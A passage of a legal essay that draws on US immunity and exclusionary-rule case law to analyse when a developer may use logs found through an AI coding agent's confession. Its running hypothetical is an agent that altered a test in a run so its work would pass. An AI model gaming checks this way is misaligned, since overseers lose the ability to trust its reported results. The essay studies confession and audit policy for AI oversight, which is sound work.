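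Whether that is true depends on how the audit was set up. If it covers the whole log store, the log of the 12 May run would still have been there on 1 July. But if the audit was originally planned for 1 September, the developer would have deleted the log on 10 August, and has it only because it held the audit early. A rolling window creates the same problem less obviously. An audit of the previous 30 days includes the 12 May run if the developer holds it on 5 June, because it reaches back to 6 May. If the developer waits until 1 July, the audit reaches back only to 1 June and misses the run. In both of these cases, the developer could truthfully say that it had planned the audit before the agent confessed, even though the audit would have missed the run if the agent had stayed silent.

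### A sanction and an exchange

Under *Murray*, the police should be in the same position as if they had not broken the law, not a worse one. *Kastigar* uses much the same language. Both cases compare what happened with what would have happened if the government had never had the information. But their purposes differ, which affects how much doubt a court should tolerate.

The exclusion of evidence in *Murray* is a sanction for unlawful searches. Because exclusion can deprive courts of reliable evidence, they don't apply it where it would deter few unlawful searches. The suspect gave up nothing in return for this protection, but a witness under immunity gave up his silence. If the government then uses his answers to build a case against him, it denies him the protection he was owed in exchange.

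The purpose of a protection can matter more than how investigators found the evidence. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Morgan* (2025) discusses *United States v. Patane*, in which a suspect who had not received the *Miranda* warnings about his rights to silence and a lawyer told a police officer where his pistol was. Five justices concluded that prosecutors could use the pistol, because he had spoken voluntarily and the warnings are only a precaution that protects the right to silence. Yet in Rogers's example from *Ponds*, the police may not use a murder weapon that they find because a suspect under immunity told a grand jury where it was. The police find the weapon through the suspect's own words in both cases, but the results differ because immunity takes the place of the right to silence itself.

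A developer's promise is much closer to immunity than to the rule in *Murray*. That rule works best if police stop making unlawful entries altogether, whereas a developer makes its promise to get more confessions from its agents.

There is still a case for being as lenient as the majority in *Murray*. The developer has no constitutional duties to its agent, and the agent may still be working on customers' code. If a planned audit would have exposed the altered test, a very strict rule would let the agent escape consequences by confessing first. This is a fair objection to a rule that protects every log an agent mentions, but it is weaker against *Kastigar*'s rule, which allows evidence that the government can prove came from elsewhere. The practical difference between the *Murray* and *Kastigar* rules is how they treat evidence when nobody can be sure whether it depended on the confession.

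The *Murray* majority relied on trial judges to reject implausible assurances, but the running example has no judge. Marshall's complaint that the officers had "complete knowledge and control" of the relevant facts applies even more strongly to the developer than to the agents in Boston.

A developer that has promised not to use what a confession leads to should therefore ask *Murray*'s questions but answer them more strictly than *Murray* requires. If the confession played a part in why or when somebody opened the log, or in how she found the relevant passage, the developer should treat the log as protected unless it can show that the agent would have faced the same evidence anyway. It should also keep the confession out of access requests altogether, which is easier than judging afterwards whether the other reasons would have been enough. And it can leave a planned audit on its original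 date. Waiting until 1 July costs four weeks, during which the developer can still repair the altered test, because repair is not a use against the agent. (A developer that wants more freedom can make a narrower promise, provided it says so before the agent confesses.)

The choice between a sanction and an exchange also matters for a log that survives only because of a confession. If the engineer preserves the log of 12 May unread, for example, an uninformed colleague might reach it in September through a customer's complaint. *United States v. Armour* (2026), decided by the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, suggests that the colleague's search would be independent under *Murray*. In 2022, Air Force investigators seized an airman's devices based on a recklessly false statement about where someone had uploaded illegal images. In 2025, still holding the devices, they obtained a new authorisation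 with an accurate account and found the same kinds of evidence again. A military judge found that the unlawful search had influenced neither the investigators' new request nor its approval. He excluded the evidence anyway, because he thought the grounds for a search would have gone stale if the investigators had not kept the devices. The higher court held in August 2026 that he should have stopped after answering *Murray*'s two questions.

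A promise modelled on immunity would probably lead to the opposite result for the log. If the agent had stayed silent, the colleague would have found nothing in September. The court in *Armour* also noted that the investigators could not lawfully have returned the devices once they knew what was on them, whereas the developer would have routinely deleted its log. The developer could avoid this problem by keeping every log for longer, provided it adopted that policy before hearing the confession.

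## Records the investigator already had

Unlike the agents in *Murray*, who had to enter a warehouse before they could seize anything, the developer in the running example already has the log of 12 May on its own servers and can open it at any time. Courts have considered a similar situation, in which police stop a person unlawfully, learn who he is, and look him up in government records made long before. If a record can be used simply because it is old and officials already held it, the developer may use the log.

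### A name and a driving record

On New Year's Day 2005, police in New York City stopped Jose Tolentino for playing music too loudly in his car. They learned his name and looked it up in the computer files of the Department of Motor Vehicles. His licence was suspended, with at least ten suspensions on at least ten dates, and prosecutors charged him with driving without a valid one. Tolentino argued that the stop was unlawful and that the police would not have obtained his driving record without it. The trial judge ruled that the record was admissible even if the stop was unlawful, and no court ever decided whether it was. Tolentino pleaded guilty in return for five years' probation.

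New York's highest court upheld the conviction in *People v. Tolentino* (2010) by five votes to two. Judge Read, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's statement in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that a defendant's "body" or identity is never itself suppressible as the fruit of an unlawful arrest. Tolentino accepted that the police could use his name. Read held that if the name was the only link between the stop and the record, they could use the record too. She thought excluding such records would do little to deter unlawful stops, because courts would already exclude anything the police found in the car.

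She also noted that the authorities already had the driving record, but said this only supported the result and was not an independent basis for it. *Tolentino* is therefore weaker authority for the date rule than it first appears.

An earlier New York case, *People v. Pleasant* (1981), is closer to the agent's confession. Police in Suffolk County arrested a man illegally and discovered that one of his guns had been used in a robbery in the Bronx. They told the Bronx police, and gave them his name and date of birth. The Bronx police got an existing photograph of him from a state bureau, and the robbery victims recognised him. The court allowed the identifications because the unlawful arrest had supplied "only defendant's identity". By Read's own account, however, the arrest had also connected his gun to the robbery, which was the reason to show those victims his photograph. An agent that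 names a run and admits to altering a test in it likewise gives the engineer both an identifier and a reason to look.

Judge Ciparick, joined by Chief Judge Lippman, dissented in *People v. Tolentino* because the police had located these particular records only by using what they learned from the stop. She did not think it mattered that a state agency had compiled the records earlier or that they were public. She feared that the police could now stop anyone illegally just to check his name against their files. She thought the records should face the same tests as other evidence, not that they had to be excluded, and she would have sent the case back for a hearing.

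The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in November 2010 to decide whether the exclusionary rule covers existing government documents about a person's identity. It heard argument on 21 March 2011, but eight days later, in *Tolentino v. New York* (2011), it dismissed the case in one sentence as "improvidently granted", which left the question open.

At oral argument, some justices suggested that Tolentino was challenging the wrong evidence. His offence was driving while suspended, and the record proved only the suspension. An officer had seen him driving. The log of 12 May is different because it shows all of the agent's misconduct.

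According to the Supreme Court's transcript, Justice Alito also asked about a record that closely resembles an unread log. Suppose New York, worried about losing the case, had checked the surveillance cameras near the stop and found a tape of Tolentino driving shortly beforehand. Could the state use the tape? Tolentino's lawyer said it could, because the tape would come from an independent source. This seems to concede too much, because although the stop could not have affected what was on the tape, the state would have checked those cameras for that time only because of the stop. Under the test in *Murray*, what prompted the search should have mattered.

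### What the police had in their grasp

A developer looking for a supporting quotation would probably choose Justice Brennan's statement in *United States v. Crews* (1980) that the exclusionary rule does not apply retroactively to information already "in official hands prior to any illegality".

In January 1974 a young man robbed a woman at gunpoint in a restroom at the Washington Monument. Six days later, police saw Crews, who was 16 and matched the description she had given, near the same restrooms. They took him to headquarters as a supposed truant and photographed him. The woman picked his photograph out of eight, then picked him out of a line-up, and later identified him in court. The trial judge found the arrest unlawful and excluded the first two identifications but allowed the one made in court. The Supreme Court agreed, because she had formed her memory of the robber before the arrest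 and was relying on that memory. The government's lawyer compared her memory to an undeveloped photograph that the police receive just after a crime but that becomes visible only at the trial, and an unread log is much like that photograph.

Brennan's sentence about official hands is narrower in context. Before the police arrested Crews, they knew who he was and suspected him of the robberies. The arrest therefore produced nothing useful that they "did not already have in their grasp". Brennan contrasted this with *Davis v. Mississippi* (1969), in which police investigating a rape rounded up and fingerprinted scores of Black youths. They found a match with a youth who would otherwise never have become a suspect, and the Court excluded his prints. On 2 June, the developer had no more reason to suspect the run of 12 May than any other run that changed a test file, so in this respect the run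 is more like Davis than Crews.

Only two other justices joined this part of Brennan's opinion. Justice White, joined by two others, thought earlier suspicion should not matter. He imagined a man arrested for one crime who implicates himself in a second when questioned without *Miranda* warnings. White would let the second crime's victim identify him in court if she could do so from her own memory, even though the police had connected him to that crime only through his answers. The developer would do better to cite White than Brennan, although White was mainly concerned with whether a defendant's face can count as evidence at all.

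Brennan also discussed *Bynum v. United States*. Bynum went to a police station to look for his brother and told an officer that he owned a car the police were seeking over a robbery. The police arrested him unlawfully and took his fingerprints, which matched a set from the scene. After an appeals court excluded those prints, the government tried him again using an older set from an FBI file, and the same court allowed the older set. The government may have gone to the file because it already knew his prints would match. But Bynum had connected himself with the car before the arrest, so the police also had a lawful reason to check his prints.

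### Fingerprints that lead to a file

Federal appeals courts disagree most directly about existing records in immigration cases. Returning to the United States illegally after deportation is a crime, and much of the proof is usually in a file the government already has on the person. In a typical case, officers stop someone unlawfully, take his fingerprints, and use them to find the file.

Cox (2009), in *United States v. Farias-Gonzalez*, allowed the file into evidence. Agents looking for gang members near Atlanta had lifted a man's sleeve to check for tattoos and later taken his prints on a portable machine, which revealed his real name and an earlier deportation. Judge Cox assumed that the search was unlawful, then weighed the harm of excluding the evidence against the misconduct that exclusion would deter. He reasoned that a court has to know whom it is trying, and that exclusion would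 often only delay the prosecution, because the government could lawfully collect new prints and charge the man again. He held that the exclusionary rule does not cover evidence that prosecutors offer only to prove who the defendant is.

For the file itself, Cox relied on *United States v. Martinez* (1975), which is probably the best precedent for the developer. The police arrested Martinez lawfully but then questioned him unlawfully, and his answers suggested that he might be in the country illegally. The government searched its own records and found his file. The court allowed the file because the government already knew who he was and an agency already had the file. The facts are almost those of the running example, with the answers in place of the confession and the file in place of the log. But the court's reasons explain only why the unlawful questioning hadn't created the file, not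 why anyone had searched for it.

Other courts ask why the officers took the prints. The Eighth Circuit excluded prints in *United States v. Guevara-Martinez* (2001) because the government offered no evidence that officers had taken them as part of routine booking, the standard processing of anyone under arrest. Ebel (2006) developed this into a rule for the Tenth Circuit in *United States v. Olivares-Rangel*. Prints from routine booking are usually admissible even after an unlawful arrest, since the authorities need to know whom they are holding. If the officers exploited the arrest to get prints for an investigation, the court must exclude both the prints and the file they led to. The record did not show why the officers had taken the prints, so the Tenth Circuit sent the case back for a hearing.

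The government had quoted Brennan's sentence about official hands. Judge Ebel replied that the Border Patrol "did not effectively have" the file, because in practice the agency had obtained it only by first taking the man's fingerprints.

Ebel also rejected the Third and Fifth Circuits' holding that a defendant cannot object to the use of the government's file on him because he has no property or possessory interest in it. He cited *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), in which officers unlawfully arrested a man named Toy, who then told them that another man had drugs. Toy could object to prosecutors using the drugs against him, although they came from the other man's house. On this reasoning, the developer would not be helped by owning the log store or by the agent having no claim to anything in it.

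The Fourth Circuit took the same approach in *United States v. Oscar-Torres* (Motz, 2007). Judge Motz stressed that fingerprints and records are inadmissible only if the police obtained them by exploiting an unlawful arrest, not simply because the police would not have obtained them without it. Her rule is therefore narrower than the but-for rule, which would protect any log the developer would not have found without the confession.

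Routine steps can be hard to distinguish from investigative ones. Stahl (2019) described a First Circuit case in which officers arrested a man for being in the country unlawfully during a sting aimed at tax-refund fraud. They fingerprinted him at booking, and prosecutors later charged him over the fraud. The court allowed the prints because, according to The Federal Docket, the officers had taken them solely to identify him.

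There is also a dispute about whether the government may take a second set of fingerprints after a court excludes the first. The Ninth Circuit let it compel the defendant to give a second set. A Ninth Circuit opinion (2006) criticized this as "effectively gutting the exclusionary rule", since the second set would accomplish exactly what the court had forbidden with the first. A developer could similarly discard the log the engineer found, wait a week, and retrieve it again under a routine request. Ebel warned that a court might also have to exclude a second set of prints if the government obtained it by exploiting the unlawful arrest.

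### Holding a record and looking at it

In decisions that favour the government, courts tend to treat a record as something the government either has or does not have. In another line of cases, courts distinguish between having a record and looking at it. For example, police may take a phone from someone they arrest, but since *Riley v. California* (2014) they have generally needed a warrant to search its contents.

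In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit applied a similar idea to a very large store of communications. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government had gathered some of the evidence under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages they send to people in the United States. Officials can later query the stored messages, for instance by searching for a person's name or email address.

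The appeals court held that the government could lawfully collect Hasbajrami's messages in this way. But it treated a later query as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that has to be reasonable in its own right, even if the collection was lawful, and sent the case back to find out what queries officials had made. In a ruling that became public in January 2025, District Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that officials had violated the Fourth Amendment by running queries about Hasbajrami without a warrant. She still refused to exclude the evidence, because the officials had acted in good faith.

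The Supreme Court had drawn a related distinction in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's criminal-history summary, or rap sheet, for a man whose family's company had won defence contracts. Much of the information in a rap sheet is already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court nevertheless held that releasing the sheet would invade the man's privacy. It saw a vast difference between scattered records that somebody might find after a diligent search, which it said had a "practical obscurity", and a computerised summary in one place. It added that if the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Act to get them. The developer's position is open to the same reply, because if the log's contents had been effectively known,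 the engineer would not have needed the confession.

Both cases protect a person's privacy, which limits their use to the agent. A developer may search its own logs without a warrant, and nothing in *Hasbajrami* suggests that an agent has a privacy right against it. *Reporters Committee* helps even less, because it concerned disclosure to outsiders. The FBI could freely consult its own rap sheets, much as the developer can consult its logs.

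Practical obscurity is also a poor basis for a promise, because it depends on how well people can search. The records in *Reporters Committee* were obscure because they were scattered. The developer's logs are all in one store, but they are obscure because there are too many for anyone to read. As search tools improve, a log that was obscure in May may be easy to find by December. The developer's promise would then protect less, even with the same wording, and the agent might have no way of knowing.

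The developer can take from *Hasbajrami* the idea that a lawful holder does something new when it queries its own records, without accepting that its agent has any rights. Once the developer treats opening the log as a separate event, it has to explain what caused that event, and having kept the log since May doesn't explain it.

### Which rule fits the log store

Applied to the log of 12 May, the rules would work out roughly as follows.

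| Source of the rule | What it depends on | Could the developer use the log? |
|---|---|---|
| *Martinez* | Whether the government already knew who the person was and held the file | Yes |
| Read in *Tolentino* | Whether a name was the only link to the record | Probably not, because the confession supplies more than a name |
| Brennan in *Crews* | Whether the police already had the evidence in their grasp | No, because nobody suspected that run |
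| Ebel and Motz | Whether officers exploited the arrest to investigate | No, because the engineer used the confession to investigate |
| Ciparick in *Tolentino* | Whether police found the record through the stop, and whether an exception applies | No, unless the developer can show an exception |

The developer already had the identifier of every run, so the engineer would have been no better off if the agent had recited all 1,000,000 of them. Her only useful information was that this run contained an altered test, which she learned from the admission. This answers an objection the developer might raise to the second row, that a run's identifier is only a name.

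Some disclosures are closer to Tolentino's name. Suppose the developer asks every agent it questions for an account number and checks each number against a list of current permissions. One agent gives its number and turns out to be using access the developer had withdrawn. The developer would have made the same check whatever the agent admitted, and it has to know which agent it is dealing with. It can reasonably leave account numbers out of its promise if it tells the agents beforehand.

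Cox's reasons for allowing identity evidence make sense in court but don't apply well to logs. The government could lawfully take Farias-Gonzalez's prints again, but the developer had only about a 1% chance of reading the log of 12 May before deleting it. Cox could also weigh the harm of excluding evidence against the deterrent effect, but a developer that has made a promise cannot keep the confession and then decide that honouring the promise does too much harm.

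Ebel's reading of "grasp" fits the log store best, but his test of purpose needs adjusting. He excused routine fingerprinting because the authorities must identify anyone they hold. The developer has no comparable need to open a log that an agent's confession points to. Even if it routinely opened every such log, it would open each one because of a confession. A routine helps the developer only if it would lead to the same logs whether or not the agents confessed.

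By the same reasoning, a log is not already in the developer's grasp just because it would have been easy to find. In May, the developer had the resources to search for altered tests but did not. If the run had already been in a reviewer's queue, the developer would have been in much the same position as the police who suspected Crews.

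## Using a confession to focus, interpret or plan

A developer that already has a log can still use a confession. Because of the confession, it might read the log sooner, interpret an ambiguous edit as cheating, or penalise an agent it would otherwise have let off. None of these uses has to produce new evidence. Lawyers call it nonevidentiary use when a prosecutor uses protected testimony like this, to plan, interpret or decide, without introducing the testimony or anything found through it as evidence. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether immunity forbids it.

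### The prosecutor who read the transcript

The best-known list of such uses comes from Matthes (1973), the Eighth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Gary R. McDaniel*. McDaniel was president of a bank in Minot, North Dakota, where examiners found irregularities in May 1969. State and federal prosecutors both began to investigate. That autumn McDaniel confessed in full to a state grand jury, in testimony that filled three volumes. A state law automatically gave him immunity, but neither the state's prosecutors nor the U.S. Attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for North Dakota, seems to have known this. The U.S. Attorney received the transcript late on the afternoon of 20 November, read all of it and returned it the next morning. McDaniel was later convicted on 11 federal counts.

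The FBI had sent the U.S. Attorney detailed reports before McDaniel testified, and a judge found that they contained all the evidence the prosecution had used. The appeals court still upheld the dismissal of the charges, because the reports did not prove that the U.S. Attorney had made no use of the confession "in some significant way short of introducing tainted evidence". The court listed six ways he might have used it, and a developer could use an AI's confession in ways similar to all six.

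| Use listed in *McDaniel* | What a developer might do after a confession |
|---|---|
| Focusing the investigation | Read this agent's logs before other agents' logs |
| Deciding to prosecute | Open a misconduct review of a run that staff had let pass |
| Refusing a plea bargain | Withdraw the agent when it would otherwise have removed one permission |
| Interpreting evidence | Treat an ambiguous edit as cheating |
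| Planning cross-examination | Choose what to ask the agent in an interview |
| Planning trial strategy | Choose which logs to show to whoever decides the penalty |

The U.S. Attorney said that he had not used the testimony, and the court did not question his honesty. But he had read the whole confession months before either of the two federal indictments, and because he did not know about the immunity, he had no reason to keep what he learned from the confession separate from his other information. The court concluded that the testimony "could not be wholly obliterated from the prosecutor's mind". A judge can check when an FBI report arrived and who wrote it, but there is no comparable record of what influenced a decision to bring charges, and even the person who made the decision may not know. Under *Kastigar*, the government had to prove that the testimony had not influenced the prosecutor's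 decision, and it lost because it could not.

Matthes stressed that the circumstances were unusual and expected that a pretrial hearing would normally settle the matter. In a 1990 law review note, *Nonevidentiary Use of Compelled Testimony and the Increased Likelihood of Conviction*, Keenan points out another unusual circumstance. The U.S. Attorney read the transcript more than two years before the Supreme Court decided *Kastigar*, so he could not have known what safeguards that decision would require. A developer that reads a confession after making a promise does not have that excuse.

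### Courts that tolerate some influence

Albert Pantone, a Pittsburgh magistrate, was convicted of taking kickbacks from a bail bondsman, but won a new trial. Before the retrial, he testified under immunity about a similar arrangement with someone else. The prosecutor who questioned him also handled the retrial. Pantone argued that a prosecutor who has heard protected testimony cannot avoid using it.

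Adams (1980), writing for the Third Circuit in *United States of America v. Albert C. Pantone*, rejected that argument, but assumed for the sake of the case that all the uses listed in *McDaniel* might count. The first trial had fixed the prosecution's evidence and strategy before Pantone testified. The prosecutor promised to present the same case again, and the court could compare the two transcripts to see whether he had. Hearing the testimony might have made the prosecutor more confident, but Adams did not think this mattered when the prosecutor had already won a conviction. *Pantone* leaves *McDaniel* standing, and shows that the government can disprove a nonevidentiary use if it has a good enough record of what it would have done anyway.

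The Second Circuit disagreed with *McDaniel* more directly. Dominic Mariani ran moving companies in New York, and prosecutors believed that he was paying off union officials. Under immunity in August 1984, he denied making any payoffs. He did admit that he knew an organised-crime figure named Jimmy Rotondo, and that his companies used non-union labour and had fallen behind on payments to the union's benefit funds. After a jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy and other charges, the trial judge found that the government had used this testimony in three ways:

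- The admissions confirmed what two government witnesses had said.
- The link to Rotondo suggested that Mariani knew how far the conspiracy reached.
- A prosecutor did not prepare to cross-examine Mariani, because the transcript persuaded him that Mariani would not take the stand.

Lumbard (1988), in *United States of America, Appellant, v. Dominic Mariani, Appellee*, reinstated the convictions. One witness had told the government about Mariani in 1982. The other began cooperating in December 1984 after pleading guilty to tax offences, and Mariani's immunized testimony had not mentioned him. Since the evidence was independent, the court refused to bar the prosecution merely because the testimony "might have tangentially influenced the prosecutor's thought processes". Lumbard feared that if such influence barred prosecution, the government could never prosecute a witness for anything he had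 testified about under immunity.

The result may well be right, but part of the reasoning is weak. Lumbard answered the point about confirmation by saying that the government did not need Mariani's admissions, because its witnesses were enough to convict him. Although the admissions were unnecessary, they could still have affected how far prosecutors trusted those witnesses.

Kelleher (1990), in *United States v. Rivieccio*, applied *Mariani* to a man who had defrauded a credit union and a bank. Bartholomew Rivieccio conceded that all the trial evidence had an independent source except the testimony of his accountant, Ralph Strafaci. He argued that prosecutors had focused on Strafaci because Rivieccio had named him in immunized testimony in 1987. But an investigator had already met Strafaci in April 1986, during a search of Rivieccio's offices, learned that he was the accountant and asked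 him to have a lawyer call. Rivieccio also complained that the government had used his immunized testimony to shape its questions to witnesses and to learn that he came across as a "wiseguy". Kelleher held that any influence on the questions was only tangential, and that Rivieccio's manner had not mattered because he never took the stand.

The concession mattered a great deal in *Rivieccio* because a defendant who accepts that nearly all the evidence is independent can object only to what the prosecutors were thinking. The testimony may have had little influence on that thinking. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition*, the prosecutor who tried the case had read one volume of the testimony and glanced at another, and by the time he prepared for trial, he remembered only that Rivieccio had authenticated some documents.

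The prosecutors in these three decisions had not read full confessions to the crimes they were prosecuting. Pantone had testified about a different scheme, Mariani had mostly denied wrongdoing, and Rivieccio's prosecutor had skipped the most substantial volume. An agent that names a run and explains what it did there gives its developer something much closer to McDaniel's three volumes. The developer could still call the influence of such a confession tangential, but the term would fit poorly.

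Keenan argues that immunity should forbid any use that makes punishment more likely. If two prosecutors have the same evidence but one knows the defence in advance, that one has an advantage. If that advantage leads to a conviction instead of an acquittal, the witness would have been better off staying silent. I find this hard to answer as an account of what the witness was promised, since immunity is supposed to leave him no worse off.

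Contrary to the usual reply, which is Lumbard's, so wide a ban would not always amount to full immunity, because the government can hand the case to somebody who has not read the testimony. Katyal, Perez and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed by the Justice Department in the later case of *Cozzi*, cite a Seventh Circuit decision that found no taint where new prosecutors had taken over. A wide ban still makes prosecution more expensive and sometimes impossible, especially for a small office.

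### *Allen* and the division between the circuits

The Second Circuit considered the meaning of "use" again in a case about LIBOR, an interest rate that banks once used to price loans. Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti had worked in the London office of Rabobank, a Dutch bank that helped set the rate. In 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority compelled them to answer questions about rigging it. British authorities promised not to use their answers against them, but the promise didn't cover evidence derived from those answers. It was about as narrow as a promise not to use an AI's confession that still allows use of the log found through it.

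American prosecutors knew this could cause problems in an American court, so they kept their investigation separate from the British one and interviewed each witness before the regulator did. But the regulator later gave Allen's and Conti's answers to a colleague, Paul Robson, as part of its own case against him. Robson marked up the transcripts and took about five pages of notes. He then became a witness for the American prosecutors, and some of what the grand jury heard could have come only from him.

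Cabranes (2017), in *United States v. Allen*, reversed both convictions and dismissed the indictment. When a government witness has read a defendant's protected testimony closely, the government must prove at least that this did not "shape, alter, or affect the evidence". A bare denial from a witness who has changed his story is not enough. (Witnesses and other readers who have seen protected testimony raise problems of their own, which the courts had already faced in the prosecution of Oliver North.)

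*Allen* made the government's task harder where testimony may have affected evidence, but it did not revive *McDaniel*. The Second Circuit acknowledged that the word "use" can cause "semantic confusion". It treated the testimony and anything derived from it as equally forbidden, then quoted *Mariani* to show that some other alleged uses have no constitutional significance. Courts in that circuit therefore ask whether the testimony affected the evidence. If it affected only the prosecutor's thinking, and only tangentially, the prosecution can go ahead.

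Katyal and colleagues and Keenan between them describe how several other circuits have ruled. Together with the decisions above, the positions are roughly these.

| Circuit | Main decisions | Nonevidentiary use |
|---|---|---|
| First | *Serrano* (1989) | Not always forbidden |
| Second | *Mariani* (1988), *Rivieccio* (1990), *Allen* (2017) | Tangential influence on prosecutors is allowed, but testimony must not affect the evidence |
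| Third | *Pantone* (1980), *Semkiw* (1983) | *McDaniel*'s list applies, but the government can sometimes prove that it made no such use |
| Seventh | *Velasco* (1992), *Cozzi* (2010) | Tangential influence on prosecutors is allowed |
| Eighth | *McDaniel* (1973), *McGuire* (1995) | Forbidden in *McDaniel*, which *McGuire* limits to its "unusual circumstances" |
| Ninth | *Crowson* (1987) | Allowed where the evidence has a prior, independent source |
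| Eleventh | *Byrd* (1985), *Schmidgall* (1994) | Allowed, because only direct and indirect evidentiary uses count |

The courts disagree less than the table suggests. The Eighth Circuit has retreated from its own decision, and none of these courts says that a prosecutor may introduce evidence derived from protected testimony. They disagree about cases where a prosecutor has read the testimony but all the evidence came from elsewhere. *Semkiw* is the clearest example on the stricter side. The government already had all its evidence when it compelled an Amtrak purchasing agent to testify, and a prosecutor on his case then reviewed his testimony. According to Keenan, the court held that the record did not show that the man was at least as well off as if he had stayed silent.

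### A tip from someone who had read the statements

An investigation can also begin because of a protected statement that the investigators never see. In August 2005, a hospital security camera filmed William Cozzi, a Chicago police officer, handcuffing a man to a wheelchair and beating him on the head with a weighted club. The department's internal investigators told Cozzi that he would lose his job if he refused to answer questions, but that nobody could use his answers in a criminal case. He later pleaded guilty to a minor state charge and received probation, and the city's police board suspended him for two years instead of dismissing him.

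In January 2008 Jody Weis, a former FBI agent about to become head of the Chicago police, emailed a contact at the FBI to ask whether it had ever investigated Cozzi for violating the man's civil rights. He attached the video and mentioned that Cozzi had falsified his statement. The FBI had not investigated Cozzi before, but it soon began to. Cozzi was charged in federal court and sentenced to 40 months in prison.

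The government never said whether Weis had read Cozzi's protected statements, so Kanne (2010), in *USA v. William Cozzi*, assumed that he had and that they were why he wrote to the FBI. The Seventh Circuit still upheld the conviction. Weis had not passed on what the statements contained, so the FBI had to start its investigation from scratch, and no federal prosecutor ever saw them. Kanne thought the court had to consider how the statements, rather than Weis himself, had influenced the investigation. The same court later rejected a related claim, summarised in ISBA's *U.S. v. Proano* (2019). An officer responsible for a shooting argued that his prosecution was tainted because FBI agents had met an internal investigator who had discussed the shooting with him.

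This separation looks artificial on the court's own assumptions. If the statements prompted Weis to write, and his email led the FBI to investigate, then the statements contributed to the investigation even though the FBI never read them. The result is easier to accept on the actual facts, because Weis had plenty of reasons to write apart from Cozzi's statements: the beating was on film, the hospital had reported it, a state court had already dealt with it, and Weis had told the press that he was unhappy with the police board's decision. But the government offered no evidence of what had prompted him, so the court did not rely on those reasons.

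A developer could easily produce a similar chain. Suppose the engineers who repair the altered test may read the agent's confession, but the staff who decide on retraining and withdrawal may not. One of the engineers asks those staff, "When did you last review this agent?" Her question mentions nothing from the confession, but it prompts them to read every log that the agent produced. If the agent carried out 2,000 of the developer's 1,000,000 runs, her question has cut the search by a factor of 500, which is equivalent to about 9 bits of information. On average, a reader would reach the log of 12 May after about 1,000 logs, which would take about 83 hours.

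*Cozzi* would probably let the developer use that log, but a developer that promised not to use anything the confession led to should not use it. Cozzi's misconduct was already notorious, whereas nobody had any reason to pick out this agent until it confessed. The promise also came from the developer as a whole, so it should still apply when one team gives another a hint.

### Focusing that finds something new

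*Kastigar* bars evidence that investigators obtain by focusing on a witness because of what he disclosed. Several of the decisions above seem to allow this. Rivieccio's prosecutors could let his testimony influence what they asked witnesses, and the FBI could open a case on Cozzi because of a tip that his statements may have prompted.

Part of the difficulty comes from *Kastigar* itself. Keenan notes that the opinion forbids using testimony "in any respect", but that it also suggests the government can meet its burden by proving an independent source for its evidence. A prosecutor who reads a confession and then decides to charge the witness with evidence he already had breaks the broader rule but satisfies the narrower one. In 1972 the Supreme Court declined to hear the nonevidentiary question and left it to the lower courts. The terminology adds to the difficulty, since Kanne treats "non-evidentiary"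 and "derivative" use as the same thing, although the two can differ.

The easiest way to separate derivative use from nonevidentiary use is to ask what the focusing produced. If it gave investigators new evidence, they made derivative use of the testimony, and *Kastigar*'s words about focusing apply directly. If it changed only what they did with evidence they already had, the use was nonevidentiary, and the circuits disagree about it. This reading reconciles most of the cases. It also shows where the courts that permit nonevidentiary use may have gone too far. A prosecutor who uses protected testimony to ask a witness better questions may get answers he would not otherwise have heard, and those answers are new evidence. Rivieccio could not argue this because he had conceded that the evidence was independent. *Cozzi* is still hard to fit with this reading because the FBI had to build its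 own case after the tip.

When using a statement to focus an investigation may have produced new evidence, courts ask whether the statement led to the discovery. In *United States v. N Gallo*, decided by the Second Circuit in 1988, the government mistakenly included a paragraph of Julie Miron's immunised testimony in a long application to extend electronic surveillance of someone else's home. The surveillance uncovered a payoff scheme that implicated her. The court found the paragraph so unimportant that it could not have influenced the government's decision to seek the order or the judge's decision to grant it. The Supreme Court asked much the same questions about the warrant in *Murray*, and they make sense here only because the surveillance found something new.

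A developer can also use a confession to plan tests that produce new evidence. Suppose that after the confession the developer writes 50 coding tasks on which altering the tests is the easiest way to succeed, and the agent alters the tests in 12 of them. The developer designed those tasks around what the agent had admitted, so the results derive from the confession even though nobody opened an old log. They would not derive from it if the developer already gave the same tasks to every agent.

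### An unread log, a flagged log and a log already read

In the running example, the confession led the engineer to a log that nobody had read, so the engineer made derivative use of the confession. *Mariani* and *Rivieccio* would not help the developer, since both depended on the evidence having an independent source. The developer could not rely on *Cozzi* either, because the engineer received the agent's account directly.

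Suppose that software had already flagged the log in May and put it in a queue, and that the engineer moves it to the front on 3 June because of the confession. *Rivieccio* seems to favour the developer, because prosecutors already knew about Strafaci when Rivieccio named him. But an investigator had also spoken to Strafaci and asked to hear from his lawyer, so he was more like a log that somebody has started to follow up than one with a high suspicion score.

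An earlier decision of the same court shows why already knowing about a source may not be enough. Harry Kurzer was an accountant for meat companies controlled by Moe Steinman. Kurzer's immunised testimony helped prosecutors to indict Steinman, who later agreed to cooperate and gave evidence that led to Kurzer's own indictment. The government had known about Steinman before it heard of Kurzer, but Feinberg (1976), in *United States of America, Appellant, v. Harry Kurzer, Appellee*, held that the trial judge still had to decide whether Kurzer's testimony had contributed to Steinman's decision to cooperate. Steinman said that he cooperated because other people in the meat trade had exposed different schemes. The judge had to consider whether Steinman was honest and whether he could tell what had persuaded him, since a decision often has several causes.

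Somebody has to decide to open a log, so the developer should ask whether the confession contributed to that decision. Suppose there are 200 logs in the queue and the engineer reads ten a day. She would have reached the log of 12 May before the end of June anyway, so the confession only changed when she read it. But suppose the log was 4,000th in a longer queue and staff were reading 50 a day. They would have read only 3,400 logs by 10 August, when the developer would have deleted this one. Moving it to the front because of the confession would then have had the same effect as finding it.

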